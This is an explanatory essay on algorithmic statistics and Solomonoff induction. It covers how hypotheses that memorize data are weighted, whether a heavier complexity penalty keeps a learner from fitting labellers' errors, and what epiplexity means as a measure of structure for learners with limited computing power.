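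A total program assigns a model to every possible string, so it also classifies strings. *Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) describes strong models as essentially the classes of simple classifications. A description of x then specifies the classification, the class containing x, and x's position in that class. Strength also helps with uniqueness, because if a minimal sufficient statistic is strong, a short total program can compute it from any other sufficient statistic of the same string.

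Some strings, called strange, have no strong minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an n-bit string with complexity 2n/3. It has a sufficient statistic of n/3 bits, but its strong sufficient statistics are all about as complex as the string itself. Strange strings are a small minority of all strings of a given length, but for some sets, nearly every random draw is strange. It is not known whether a model that is the simplest only among the strong ones is unique.

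Restricting the allowed models more tightly makes the search easier but can miss simple patterns. Banerjee studies classifications based on symmetry, which put two strings in the same class if an allowed transformation turns one into the other. Allowing every rearrangement of the set of strings gives all the strong models. With only linear transformations, in which each new bit is the parity of some of the old ones, certain strings with almost no sophistication appear to have no adequate model much simpler than themselves. Banerjee proves that any space of symmetry hypotheses small enough to search will miss some simple structure. A failed search therefore shows only that a string has little symmetry of the kind considered, and the string may still have a simple pattern.

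### A curve with a gentle bend

The theory is exact only up to small terms, so the definition of a sufficient statistic needs a tolerance. A model is c-sufficient if its two-part code is at most c bits longer than K(x). For the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, the choice of c matters little, because a tolerance of 65 bits reduces the minimal model only from 10 bits to 3.

Vereshchagin describes strings for which the choice matters a great deal. Suppose K(x) is k bits and the structure function is a straight line, falling from k + α noise bits with an empty model to zero noise bits with a model of k bits. At i model bits, the total length exceeds K(x) by α(1 − i/k). Setting this excess equal to c gives the complexity of the minimal c-sufficient model:

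i = k − kc/α.

When k is 1,000,000 and α is 1,000, each model bit removes 1.001 bits of noise, compared with exactly 1 bit when a model only memorizes.

| Tolerance in bits | Complexity of the minimal model in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 990,000 |
| 100 | 900,000 |
| 500 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Each bit of tolerance moves the boundary by 1,000 bits. Switching programming languages can easily change description lengths by 500 bits, or about 60 characters of code, which could move half of the string's information from structure to noise. The formula also has an error of order k·log n/α. For a string of two million bits, this is some multiple of 21,000 bits, so the difference between the first two rows is within the formula's error.

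Levin's argument applies to these strings too. Until the model is nearly as complex as the string, the deficiency stays well above the logarithmic terms, so the string is nonstochastic and should not occur in nature. But the argument assumes that all models are allowed. If a researcher fits polynomials to ordinary measurements, and each new coefficient takes 20 bits to state and removes 20.1 bits of noise, the curve bends just as gently even though the data contain no halting information. The researcher can then report the whole curve, or state the tolerance along with the model's size.

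## How much weight does Solomonoff induction give to hypotheses that memorize the past?

Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, including every program that stores the data so far. How much these programs can harm its predictions therefore depends on their weights.

### The universal mixture

Let ν be a hypothesis, and let ν(x) be the probability it gives to data that begin with the string x. The universal mixture is

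ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where the sum runs over all computable hypotheses and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Once the learner has seen x, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new weight, its posterior:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x).

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by these new weights. To compare two hypotheses we need only the product w(ν) ν(x), since ξ(x) is the same for both. Taking −log₂ of this product gives K(ν) − log₂ ν(x), which is the length of a two-part code for x with ν as the model, so each extra bit of code length halves a hypothesis's weight.

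As Sterkenburg explains, no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. The usual definition therefore sums over a slightly larger class that a program can list, whose members may assign some probability to the sequence stopping.

### Three hypotheses about one string

The table compares a law with two ways of storing the earlier 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, whose structure function levels off at a 10-bit model. The figures ignore constants that depend on the programming language.

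| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total | Weight compared with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands on 1 a tenth of the time | 5 | 469 | 474 | 1 |
| A raw table of the string, then zeros forever | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2^(−526) |
| A compressed table of the string, then zeros forever | at most 491 | 0 | at most 491 | at least 2^(−17) |

Five bits can specify one of 32 possible biases, which is about as many as 1,000 tosses can distinguish. The raw table has negligible weight. The compressed table needs only the 474 bits of the shortest description, plus enough bits to specify where the record ends.

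That statement takes K(n) bits, where n is the length of the record. The number 1,000 has 10 binary digits, but a self-delimiting program must also mark where they end. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) describes a code that starts with the number of digits, writing each bit of that number twice, and then lists the digits themselves. This takes m + 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant for a string of m bits, or about 17 bits when m is 10, ignoring the constant. The compressed table therefore has at least about 1/130,000 of the coin's weight.

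The 17-bit gap is about two characters of program text, so in any real programming language the ignored constants could be larger than the gap. The gap's growth is more informative. It is at most about 29 bits for a million tosses and 40 bits for a billion, although the compressed record of a billion tosses takes up about 469 million bits.

### Why storing a toss costs no more than predicting it badly

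A coin law and a compressed table get such similar weights because each bit of noise halves the weight of either one. If a fair coin lands on 1, the hypothesis "fair coin" gave that result a probability of one half, so its weight halves. A program that stores the result needs one more bit, which also halves its weight.

The Solomonoff prior M(x) uses a universal computer that runs a tape of coin flips as its program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains why M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, even though M counts only deterministic programs. On the tape, the biased coin is a short decoder followed by random bits, which the decoder turns into tosses at a rate of about 0.47 bits per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the decoder has read about 469 random bits. The rest of the tape is still random, so the next toss is a 1 with probability one tenth.

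The compressed table can start with the same decoder and the same 469 bits, but it also contains the number 1,000 and an instruction to stop reading the tape at that point. Both programs contain the record's noise, so we can't tell which one memorizes by counting the stored bits.

When the evidence is noisy, Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis that memorizes it about K(n) bits less weight than the true law, where n is the length of the evidence. The memorizing hypothesis starts with a low weight because its complexity is at least that of the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter describe this as an automatic penalty on a hypothesis that "hard codes" the evidence. But the true law loses nearly as much weight by giving the evidence a low probability.

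A complicated law can even start with less weight than the tables. In the planets example, the law and starting conditions took 10,000 bits and saved 24 bits on each measurement. Until about the 417th measurement, a plain table of the positions is shorter and so has more weight. By the thousandth, the description that uses the law is about 14,000 bits shorter than the table.

### Why prediction survives

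For every record length n, then, there are hypotheses that follow the true law for n bits and then do something else, with about 2^(−K(n)) of the law's weight. The learner meets a new group of them at every step. They do limited harm in total because

Σ 2^(−K(n)) ≤ 1, summed over all n.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* gives the standard proof that 2^(−K(n)), summed over all n, is at most 1. No self-delimiting program is a prefix of another, so a random tape can start with the shortest program for at most one n. It starts with the program for a given n with probability 2^(−K(n)), and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events sum to at most 1.

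A similar argument covers the stored records themselves. Let m(x) be the combined weight of all self-delimiting programs that print x and stop, and let P be the true law. If we average the ratio m(x)/P(x) under P over all records of one length, P(x) cancels and leaves the sum of m(x) over those records. These sums total at most 1 across all lengths. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes...*, review the sharper result that, for a typical sequence from P, the ratios for its prefixes have a finite sum and therefore shrink towards zero.

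Hypotheses that memorize the past still visibly affect some individual predictions. For a sequence of ones, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the predicted probability of a 0 after n ones is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify 1,000,000. They admit that this looks absurd, but reply that the probability is negligible in both cases and that a learner who has lost count would average out the peaks.

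Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error in 1978. In the form that Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it, if a computable distribution P generates the sequence, then

Σ E[(P(0 | past) − M(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ K(P) ln 2 + a constant,

where the sum runs over all positions in the infinite sequence and E is the average over sequences drawn from P.

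The proof starts from the inequality M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) P(x), which holds up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg's bound on prediction loss then implies that the mixture's total loss exceeds the true law's by at most about K(P) bits, however long the sequence. At each step, the expected extra loss, converted to natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared error in the mixture's probability of a 0. Adding up the steps gives the bound on the total expected squared error.

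For the 5-bit biased coin, the total expected squared error is at most 1.7 plus the constant. Every prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to this total, so apart from the constant we should expect at most about 170 such predictions, however long the sequence runs. For the planetary law of ten thousand bits, the limit on the total is about 3,500.

The bound does not restrict when the errors occur. Suppose the true law is "a biased coin for 1,000 tosses, then zeros forever". This law takes up to 17 more bits to describe than the coin alone, which adds about 6 to the bound. Because the learner gives some weight to hypotheses in which a pattern stops, it can recover quickly if one of them is true.

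Even when the total number of errors is large, almost all of them may come at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The error bound for the whole sequence is then on the order of a million. After the first copy, the bound on the remaining errors is only a constant, because the rest of the sequence is simple given the picture. The learner has to store a million patternless bits and needs them for every later prediction.

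### Harmless and harmful memorizers

Some programs store part of the record and then predict with the true law. For example, a program can store the first 200 tosses and treat all later ones as tosses of the biased coin. From toss 201 onward, it makes the same predictions as the coin law, so later data cannot change its weight relative to the law. Its weight stays at least about 1/16,000 of the law's, but this does not make predictions of later tosses worse.

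The program that prints zeros after toss 1,000 harms predictions, but not for long. Each further 0 raises its weight by about 11 percent relative to the coin law, because the program gave that 0 a probability of 1 and the coin law gave it 0.9. The first 1 reduces the program's weight to zero. That 1 takes ten tosses to appear on average, and the chance of going 50 tosses without one is about half a percent. A similar program that switches to zeros at toss 5,000 is harmless until then.

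At any moment, much of the weight on memorizing programs is on ones that currently predict well. The learner's predictions can be nearly perfect while its weight is spread over hypotheses that disagree about the past or the distant future.

### The Prequential Problem

Anyone who has the Solomonoff mixture's probabilities for the next observation can predict just as well without knowing the weights of the hypotheses behind them. Cole Wyeth calls this the "Prequential Problem" in *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*. He concludes that building a strong predictor is easier than understanding its ontology, meaning the things and laws in its model of the world.

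*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, by Leon Lang, and its comments discuss how two different sets of weights can give exactly the same mixture. Suppose three hypotheses agree about everything except the first bit, which is always 0 under A, always 1 under B, and a fair coin toss under C. One learner gives each hypothesis a third of the weight, and another gives half to A, half to B and nothing to C. Both learners make the same predictions, but the first puts two thirds of its weight on hypotheses that memorize the first bit, while the second puts all of its weight on them.

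Both learners predict that the first bit will be 0 with probability one half, and all their later predictions are also the same. Suppose the first bit is a 0. The first learner now gives A two thirds of the weight and C one third, so it leaves open whether the bit was fixed or random. The second learner gives A all the weight. They disagree about what was law and what was noise, but no test of their predictions can reveal this.

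Solomonoff's bound guarantees only the accuracy of the predictions. We would have to look inside a predictor to learn which hypotheses it relies on, and even then the answer may depend on how we divide the mixture into hypotheses.

### A rule inside unpredictable data

Solomonoff's bound also requires a computable process to generate the entire sequence. Real data often combine a simple rule with material that nobody can model. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of images of written characters, each followed by its label. The rule linking image to label may be fairly simple even if no computable distribution generates the images. In the paper's simplest case, the odd-numbered bits of a sequence are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it.

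The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct repeated bit provably tends to 1. The same holds for any rule that a program can apply, if the program always halts and either predicts the next bit correctly or makes no prediction.

The proof centers on memorizing hypotheses, the programs that reproduce the record x and then get the next repeated bit wrong. A computer that has the rule can run such a program and stop it at the first violation. Because the violation marks where the record ends, the program serves as a self-delimiting description of x with one wrong bit added. Together, these programs therefore have about as much weight as a compressed table of x, or 2^(−K(x)). Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved in 2010, in unpublished work, that this weight's share of M(x) approaches zero as x grows along any infinite sequence.

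The result requires a correction to M. Some programs stop printing, so M's probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence ends. Solomonoff normalized M by rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues show that without this step, there is a sequence of repeated bits on which the probability of the correct bit never converges to 1.

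Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of the 2010 proof, and gave their own proof for rules that a program can check on any string. Their proof also shows how fast the errors shrink. If we raise each error to any fixed power above 1, the sum of the results is finite, although their upper bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule. The plain sum of the errors can be infinite, which they showed by adapting Andreev and Kumok's proof that the shares of the compressed tables can have an infinite sum along a sequence.

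The divergence is very slow. They prove only that the sum keeps reaching some multiple of log N / log log N after N bits, and that ratio is about 5 for a million bits and about 100 for 10^300 bits. Even so, the divergence means that the learner can become almost certain of each next repeated bit and still assign zero probability to the pattern lasting forever, given the odd bits as they arrive. Wyeth concludes that "updating on the unpredictable can damage your beliefs about the predictable".

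The sequences that cause this are incomputable, and no computable random process has any chance of producing one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also describe a remedy for learners that know in advance which bits they have to predict. In this "online" version, hypotheses receive the other bits as inputs, so a hypothesis about labels doesn't have to describe the images. For a rule of k bits, the total error is then at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are.

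### One best hypothesis instead of the mixture

Most practical learners choose a single model. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is, in the abstract, a search for the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code. They compare choosing that single hypothesis with keeping the whole mixture of hypotheses.

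In one example, the true sequence consists entirely of ones. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal weights. One is the true law, and each of the others predicts ones up to its own position and then zeros forever. The single-hypothesis predictor compares the best hypothesis for "the record, then 0" with the best for "the record, then 1". At each of the first 999 steps, one hypothesis switches to zeros, and it has the same weight as the true law, so the predictor gives each outcome a probability of one half.

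In the mixture, only one hypothesis in 1,000 predicts a 0 at the first step, and the others, including all those that will switch later, predict a 1. Counting the errors for both outcomes, the total squared error is about 1.3 for the mixture and about 500 for the single-hypothesis predictor. The mixture does better because the memorizing hypotheses that are still correct at this step outweigh the one that is wrong. A predictor that uses only the best hypothesis for each outcome doesn't benefit from them.

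If the true law has starting weight w, the mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w). If only the single best hypothesis is used to predict, Poland and Hutter's limit is 1/w + ln(1/w). For a law of 100 bits, with w = 2^-100, these limits are about 69 and about 10^30. Poland and Hutter prove that the larger limit is the best possible for hypotheses and weights in general, apart from a constant factor.

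The practical difference may be much smaller. In another of their examples, with coins of slightly different biases, the total error is also large, but the individual errors fall in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable. The example with the ones also depends on its equal weights. If a hypothesis that switches at step n had only 2^(−K(n)) of the true law's weight, the probabilities given to a 0 would add up to at most 1 over all steps, even with a single best hypothesis on each side.

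### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's theory gives a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. They start with no preference, treating all programs of a given length as equally likely. A short program can be padded to that length in many more ways than a long one, so short programs get more weight. In Lang's version, if we assume only that a randomly chosen program generates our history, a preference for simple laws follows, and the bound shows that the resulting predictions succeed.

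Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff induction does not justify Occam's razor, and that its real assumption is that the data come from an effective process, one that a computer could carry out. His more recent work gives a further reason. Instead of filling the program tape with fair coin flips, we could use a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, which would make a program of ten 1s far more likely than a program of two 0s. With suitable universal machines, this produces exactly the same class of predictors. They succeed because they give every hypothesis some weight, whichever description we use.

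The limit on memorizing hypotheses holds for any set of prior weights, because it relies only on the weights of infinitely many hypotheses having a finite sum. Different weights could change whether the hypothesis that breaks off at toss 1,000 has more weight than the one that breaks off at toss 982,093, but the total weight of those that break off after toss n would still approach zero as n grows.

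Defenders can reply that the universal weights are still the best choice. Lang argues, following Wyeth, that no weighting a program can approximate from below gives any hypothesis more than a constant times its universal weight, so none can improve on Solomonoff's bound by more than a constant. The constant depends on how complex the rival weighting is. A weighting that favours one particular 1,000-bit hypothesis would normally take about 1,000 bits to describe.

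Solomonoff induction has an advantage over weightings that are simple to describe, but the advantage depends on which universal machine defines "simple". Sterkenburg points out that the theory's guarantees apply to every universal machine, including one whose shortest programs contain a particular table of data. Solomonoff proposed the theory as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine, and that no computable method keeps the guarantee of success on all computable sequences. He thinks researchers would do better to work out which assumptions their own learning methods make and what kinds of data those assumptions suit.

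## Would a heavier penalty on complexity keep a learner from fitting errors?

Solomonoff induction learns to predict whatever its data contain. If a person sorts pictures into "dog" and "not a dog" and makes predictable mistakes, the learner will eventually predict the mistakes too. A child, however, can learn what a dog is from a parent who mistakes some wolves for dogs. Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment theory on the forum LessWrong, raised this difference in a comment on Jonas Hallgren's post about automating safety research. Kaarel suggested penalizing the length of a hypothesis more heavily than its misfit, the number of bits needed to pick out the data given the hypothesis. A simple rule that leaves the mistakes unexplained might then beat a longer one that predicts them.

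Another commenter replied that the learner could choose a universal predictor as its hypothesis. Such a predictor has a short program and applies only the ordinary complexity penalty internally, so the heavier penalty doesn't help. Kaarel accepted this for sequences, but thought the objection might fail if a hypothesis has to handle each picture separately, using fresh random bits each time.

### Pricing the bits of a program

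In Kaarel's version, a hypothesis f is a program that takes a picture x and gives a probability to each label y. Its total cost is

c·K(f) − Σ log₂ f(y | x),

where the sum is the misfit over all labelled pictures and c is the price of a program bit. With c = 1, the cheapest hypothesis is the one with the most weight in the ordinary Solomonoff posterior.

Suppose there are 100,000 labels. A 1,000-bit rule gets 95 percent of them right, and a further 10,000 bits describe the errors exactly. The rule has to include a 5 percent chance that any label is flipped, because otherwise it would give the labels it gets wrong a probability of zero and its misfit would be infinite. Each of the 95,000 labels that agree with the rule then adds 0.074 bits to the misfit, and each of the 5,000 others adds 4.32 bits, for a total of about 28,640 bits.

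| Hypothesis | Program bits | Misfit bits | Cost at c = 1 | Cost at c = 10 | Cost at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is a fair coin flip | about 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The rule, with 5 percent of labels flipped | 1,000 | 28,640 | 29,640 | 38,640 | 128,640 |
| The rule and a description of the errors | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 | 110,000 | 1,100,000 |

Under the ordinary penalty on complexity, the hypothesis that fits the errors scores much better than one that doesn't. The known guarantees do not help because they are about predicting the labels, and a learner that converges on the right probabilities for this person's labels converges on the person's errors too. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, extended the theory to unordered sets of input-output pairs and gave a convergence theorem for them. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation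 out of distribution* shows that the standard error bound still holds when a learner predicts labels from inputs.

Describing the errors takes 10,000 program bits and reduces misfit by 28,640 bits, or 2.864 per program bit, so it stops being worthwhile once the penalty c exceeds that ratio. The rule itself takes 1,000 program bits and reduces misfit by 71,360 bits compared with coin flips, so it stays worthwhile until c reaches about 71. Among these three hypotheses, the simple rule therefore scores best for any c between about 2.9 and 71.

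If the errors had no pattern, the simple rule and the hypothesis that fits the errors would roughly tie at the ordinary penalty weight of 1, as a true model and a stored copy of the data do, and any slightly higher weight would favor the simple rule. Predictable mistakes are harder to exclude because they count as structure in algorithmic statistics.

### More data moves the window

The misfit grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the programs stay the same length. Both ends of the window therefore move.

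| Number of labels | Lowest price at which the rule wins | Highest price at which the rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 7.1 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 29 | 714 |

With 10,000 labels, the ordinary penalty is already in the range where the learner selects the simple rule. If c stays at 10, the learner selects coin flips until it has about 14,000 labels, then the simple rule until it has about 349,000, and after that it fits the errors. Kaarel noted that the penalty would have to grow with the data set.

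When the complexity penalty is multiplied by c = 10, a learner with 100,000 labels gives every hypothesis exactly ten times the score that an ordinary learner would give it with 10,000 labels and the same share of errors. Both learners therefore rank the hypotheses in the same order, and the heavier penalty has the same effect as counting each label as a tenth of a label. The simple rule wins whenever the number of labels divided by c is between about 1,400 and 34,900. A learner that always stays in that range never lets its evidence add up beyond a fixed amount. Extra labels still make the measured error rate more accurate, but they no longer strengthen the case for a more complicated hypothesis.

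### A universal predictor among the hypotheses

If a hypothesis can use all the earlier pictures and labels to predict the next label, as in sequence prediction, then the universal mixture of all programs is one of the available hypotheses. Suppose the program for this mixture takes 500 bits. The mixture gives a weight of about 2^(−11,000) to the 11,000-bit hypothesis that predicts every label correctly, so the mixture's misfit on the whole data set is at most about 11,000 bits.

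At c = 10, the mixture's total is 16,000 bits, with 5,000 for its program and 11,000 for its misfit. This is less than half the simple rule's total. The mixture has a lower total than all three hypotheses in the table at every value of c from about 1.05 to 178, which covers the whole window. After enough labels, it predicts the person's errors, just as the ordinary learner does.

The heavier penalty fails because the learner can move the bits of the rule out of the program. The penalty is c for each bit in the program, but only one bit, counted as misfit, for each bit the learner leaves out and lets the mixture infer from the labels. Vitányi prevents a similar trick with sophistication by allowing only total functions as models. That safeguard doesn't help much here, because a mixture that gives every program a generous time limit also always produces an output.

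### Separate random bits for each picture

In Kaarel's function case, a hypothesis takes only the current picture as input. The universal mixture can still be a hypothesis, but it scores very poorly because it can no longer use earlier labels to predict later ones.

Let w(f) be the mixture's weight on program f. In sequence prediction, the mixture gives the whole list of labels the probability

Σ w(f) · f(y₁ | x₁) · f(y₂ | x₂) · …,

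where the sum runs over all programs. This is the same as drawing one program at random and using it for every picture. The mixture pays about 11,000 bits for the error-fitting program once, and all 100,000 labels benefit. If each picture has its own random bits, the mixture must draw a new program each time, and the probability becomes

[Σ w(f) · f(y₁ | x₁)] · [Σ w(f) · f(y₂ | x₂)] · …

The 1,000-bit rule now has a weight of about 2^(−1,000) for every picture, from first to last, so it has almost no influence on any prediction. Unless short programs do well on these pictures, the mixture predicts little better than coin flips. Kaarel added that if all the pictures shared one string of random bits, the learner could again build a bad hypothesis of the kind that succeeds in sequence prediction.

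This is a good reason to think the hypothesis in the objection fails, but it does not rule out other short programs that predict some of the errors from the picture alone.

### Which models a price can select

Suppose a hypothesis's total penalty is its misfit in bits plus c times its program length in bits. If we plot each hypothesis as a point, with program length on the horizontal axis and misfit on the vertical, hypotheses with the same total lie on a line of slope −c. The hypothesis with the smallest total is the first point this line touches as it slides up from below. The convex hull of the points is the shape a string stretched around them would make. For any c, the line first meets the hull's lower edge, either at a corner or along the segment between two corners, so a hypothesis above that edge never has the smallest total.

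In the example, a half-finished description of the errors is such a point. Suppose 5,000 extra program bits predict 2,500 of the 5,000 errors. The remaining errors make up 2.5 percent of the labels, so the misfit is about 16,900 bits. At the same program length, the straight line from the simple rule to the full description is at 14,320 bits, so the half-finished description is above the hull. As the penalty per program bit falls below 2.864, the learner goes directly from ignoring the errors to predicting all of them.

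A researcher who does not know the length of the rule could run the learner with many different complexity penalties and see which hypothesis it selects most consistently. Here it selects the same rule over a 25-fold range of penalties, which is a sign that the curve of remaining misfit against program length has a sharp corner. Kaarel suggested plotting this curve to find where its slope changes. In sequence prediction, the curve has no such corner at the simple rule. Once the program is long enough to hold the universal mixture, each further program bit reduces the misfit by at most about one bit.

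The simple rule can also be above the hull, and then no penalty selects it. In the example, this happens if describing the errors takes fewer than about 401 bits. Suppose the person labels every wolf as a dog, and the program needs only 300 more bits to include this mistake. Each of these bits reduces the misfit by 95 bits, compared with 71 for each bit of the rule. Any penalty high enough to remove the mistake about wolves would also remove the whole concept of a dog. More data cannot fix this, because both reductions grow at the same rate.

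Four hundred bits is about 50 characters of program text, which may be enough to describe many human mistakes to a learner that already has the relevant concepts. Kaarel's comment also proposes measuring simplicity relative to what the learner already understands. Suppose a pupil knows that examples usually help with abstract ideas. If a teacher calls an idea abstract but examples of it don't help, the pupil has some reason to doubt the teacher. This check uses the concept's purpose, which a list of labels does not include.

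### A fixed limit on complexity

We could limit the length of programs instead of raising the penalty on complexity, and choose the program within the limit that has the least misfit. This is how the structure function works, and unlike a penalty weight, the limit does not have to change as the data set grows. It can also select models above the hull. In the wolf example, any limit from 1,000 to 1,299 bits selects the simple rule, although no penalty weight does.

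The limit is hard to choose. With the original 10,000-bit errors, a limit of 6,000 bits leaves room for the rule and half the description of the errors, and a learner that minimizes misfit will use all 6,000 bits. A limit of 900 bits excludes the rule. Kaarel worried that a wrong limit would give nonsense. The limit would have to match the length of the rule closely, and that length depends on the programming language, whereas the weight of a complexity penalty can be wrong by a factor of several and still select the same rule. A limit also doesn't exclude the universal mixture in sequence prediction, because the mixture's program is short.

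### Giving the evidence less weight

Statisticians use a similar adjustment called a tempered posterior. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying by its starting weight:

new weight ∝ 2^(−K(f)) · (probability of the labels under f)^η.

Setting η to 1/c ranks the hypotheses in the same order as a complexity penalty of c, but with less extreme weights. At c = 10, the heavier penalty favors the simple rule over the error-fitting hypothesis by a factor of 2^71,360, while the tempered posterior favors it by a factor of 2^7,136.

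Peter Grünwald's "safe Bayesian" method uses tempering for a different problem, where every available hypothesis is wrong. He and Thijs van Ommen studied regressions in which every hypothesis assumed that the noise level was the same at all data points, when it actually varied. As data accumulated, the ordinary posterior moved towards worse and more complicated models. His method tries several values of η and keeps the one for which hypotheses drawn from the posterior best predict each observation from the earlier ones.

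In the dog-label example, one hypothesis predicts every label, including the wrong ones. Adjusting η to improve label prediction therefore gives no reason to make it small enough to exclude that hypothesis. Someone would have to choose such a small η for another reason, such as knowing that the labels contain errors the learner should not copy.

The effect of a heavier penalty also depends on how complexity is measured. The statistician David Bickel proposes shifting prior weight towards simpler distributions, on the grounds that more complicated ones tend to need more coincidences to arise. He measures a distribution's complexity by its entropy. The hypothesis that fits the errors predicts every label with certainty, so it has the lowest possible entropy, zero, while the simple rule has 0.286 bits per label. A stronger preference for low entropy would therefore favour the hypothesis that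 fits the errors.

### What a counterexample would need

Kaarel's argument compares only a handful of hypotheses and does not show that the simple rule beats all the others. Kaarel had not spent long looking for a proof or for other bad hypotheses, and described the example as somewhat cherry-picked. Kaarel also thought it very unlikely that a steeper penalty would come close to solving the general problem.

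A proof would have to cover every program that takes a single picture, and it would need assumptions about the errors, as the wolf example shows. It is not enough to assume that a complete description of the errors takes 10,000 bits, because a much shorter program might predict some of them. Suppose that adding 100 bits to the rule correctly predicted a third of the errors. The misfit would fall to about 21,100 bits, and the 1,100-bit program would score better than the simple rule at every penalty in the window. A fair share of human errors could have this form, with a few simple habits causing many of the mistakes and a long list of oddities causing the rest.

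In a different counterexample for the function case, each input would contain earlier labelled pictures along with the new one. A short program could then learn from those examples, even with fresh random bits every time. With enough examples in each input, it could learn the person's errors while staying short, and so avoid the heavier penalty in the same way as the universal mixture does in sequence prediction.

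## What counts as structure for a learner with limited computing power?

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but not how long the program takes to run. A data set can therefore have a very short description that no practical learner could find or use.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. From a 256-bit seed it can produce a million-bit string whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 plus the length of the generator. A learner that sees only the output would have to find the seed among 2^256 possibilities, so in practice it can only guess the next bit.

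A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the rule. Under some rules, small patterns travel along the row and collide. A learner with enough time can predict the row a million steps ahead by applying the rule a million times, but one with less time has to know which patterns exist, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Encoding that knowledge takes a longer program than the rule itself.

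### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide data into structure and noise for a learner with a fixed computing budget. Let X be a random string of n bits, which in machine learning usually stands for a whole data set. A model is a program that can do two things within T(n) steps. It can compute the probability of any given string, and it can draw a random string with those probabilities. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimizes

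|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term, the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with P*. If two programs tie, the shorter one counts.

A string of n fair coin flips has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits but an epiplexity of only a few bits, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution. A string that is equally likely to be 010101... or 101010... has almost none of either.

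Averaging over X breaks the tie between the true model and a stored copy of the data. The same program has to encode every string X might be, so storing one run of coin flips doesn't help encode the others. But a fact that stays the same in every draw can go into the program if it saves more bits than it takes up. If the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia appears in thousands of documents, it counts as structure on the same terms as a rule of grammar.

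Finzi and colleagues show that the simpler approach of adding a time limit to Koppel's sophistication makes the sophistication of every string trivially small. Sophistication requires a model to be a total function, which normally excludes a universal computer. But a universal computer with a clock can print 0 when time runs out, so it halts on every input and qualifies as a model. The string's shortest fast program then becomes the input to this model, so all the structure ends up in the noise part.

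Epiplexity rules this out by requiring a model to compute probabilities as well as produce strings. A pseudorandom generator can quickly produce a string from a random seed, but it would have to search through the seeds to compute the probability of a given string.

### Why pseudorandom strings count as noise

Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random bits, except with a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Let ε be the largest advantage that any such test achieves. For a generator that stretches k bits to n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

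H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and the time limit T is any polynomial. Since ε shrinks faster than one over any power of k, the output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its Shannon entropy is only k bits.

The proof turns every model into a test that, for a given number t, accepts a string if the model encodes it in at most n − t bits. This means that the model gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^(−t). The generator's output can pass with probability at most ε higher than that, because otherwise the test would distinguish it from random strings. Adding up these probabilities for every t from 1 to n limits the model's expected saving to 1 + nε bits. The uniform distribution already encodes the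 output in about n bits, so a longer program can save almost nothing.

### A weak guarantee that structure exists

Proving that data with high epiplexity exist is harder. Finzi and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient program can invert them with more than a negligible chance of success. Much of cryptography rests on this assumption. It implies that pseudorandom functions also exist. Such a function F uses a secret key K to turn each input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key.

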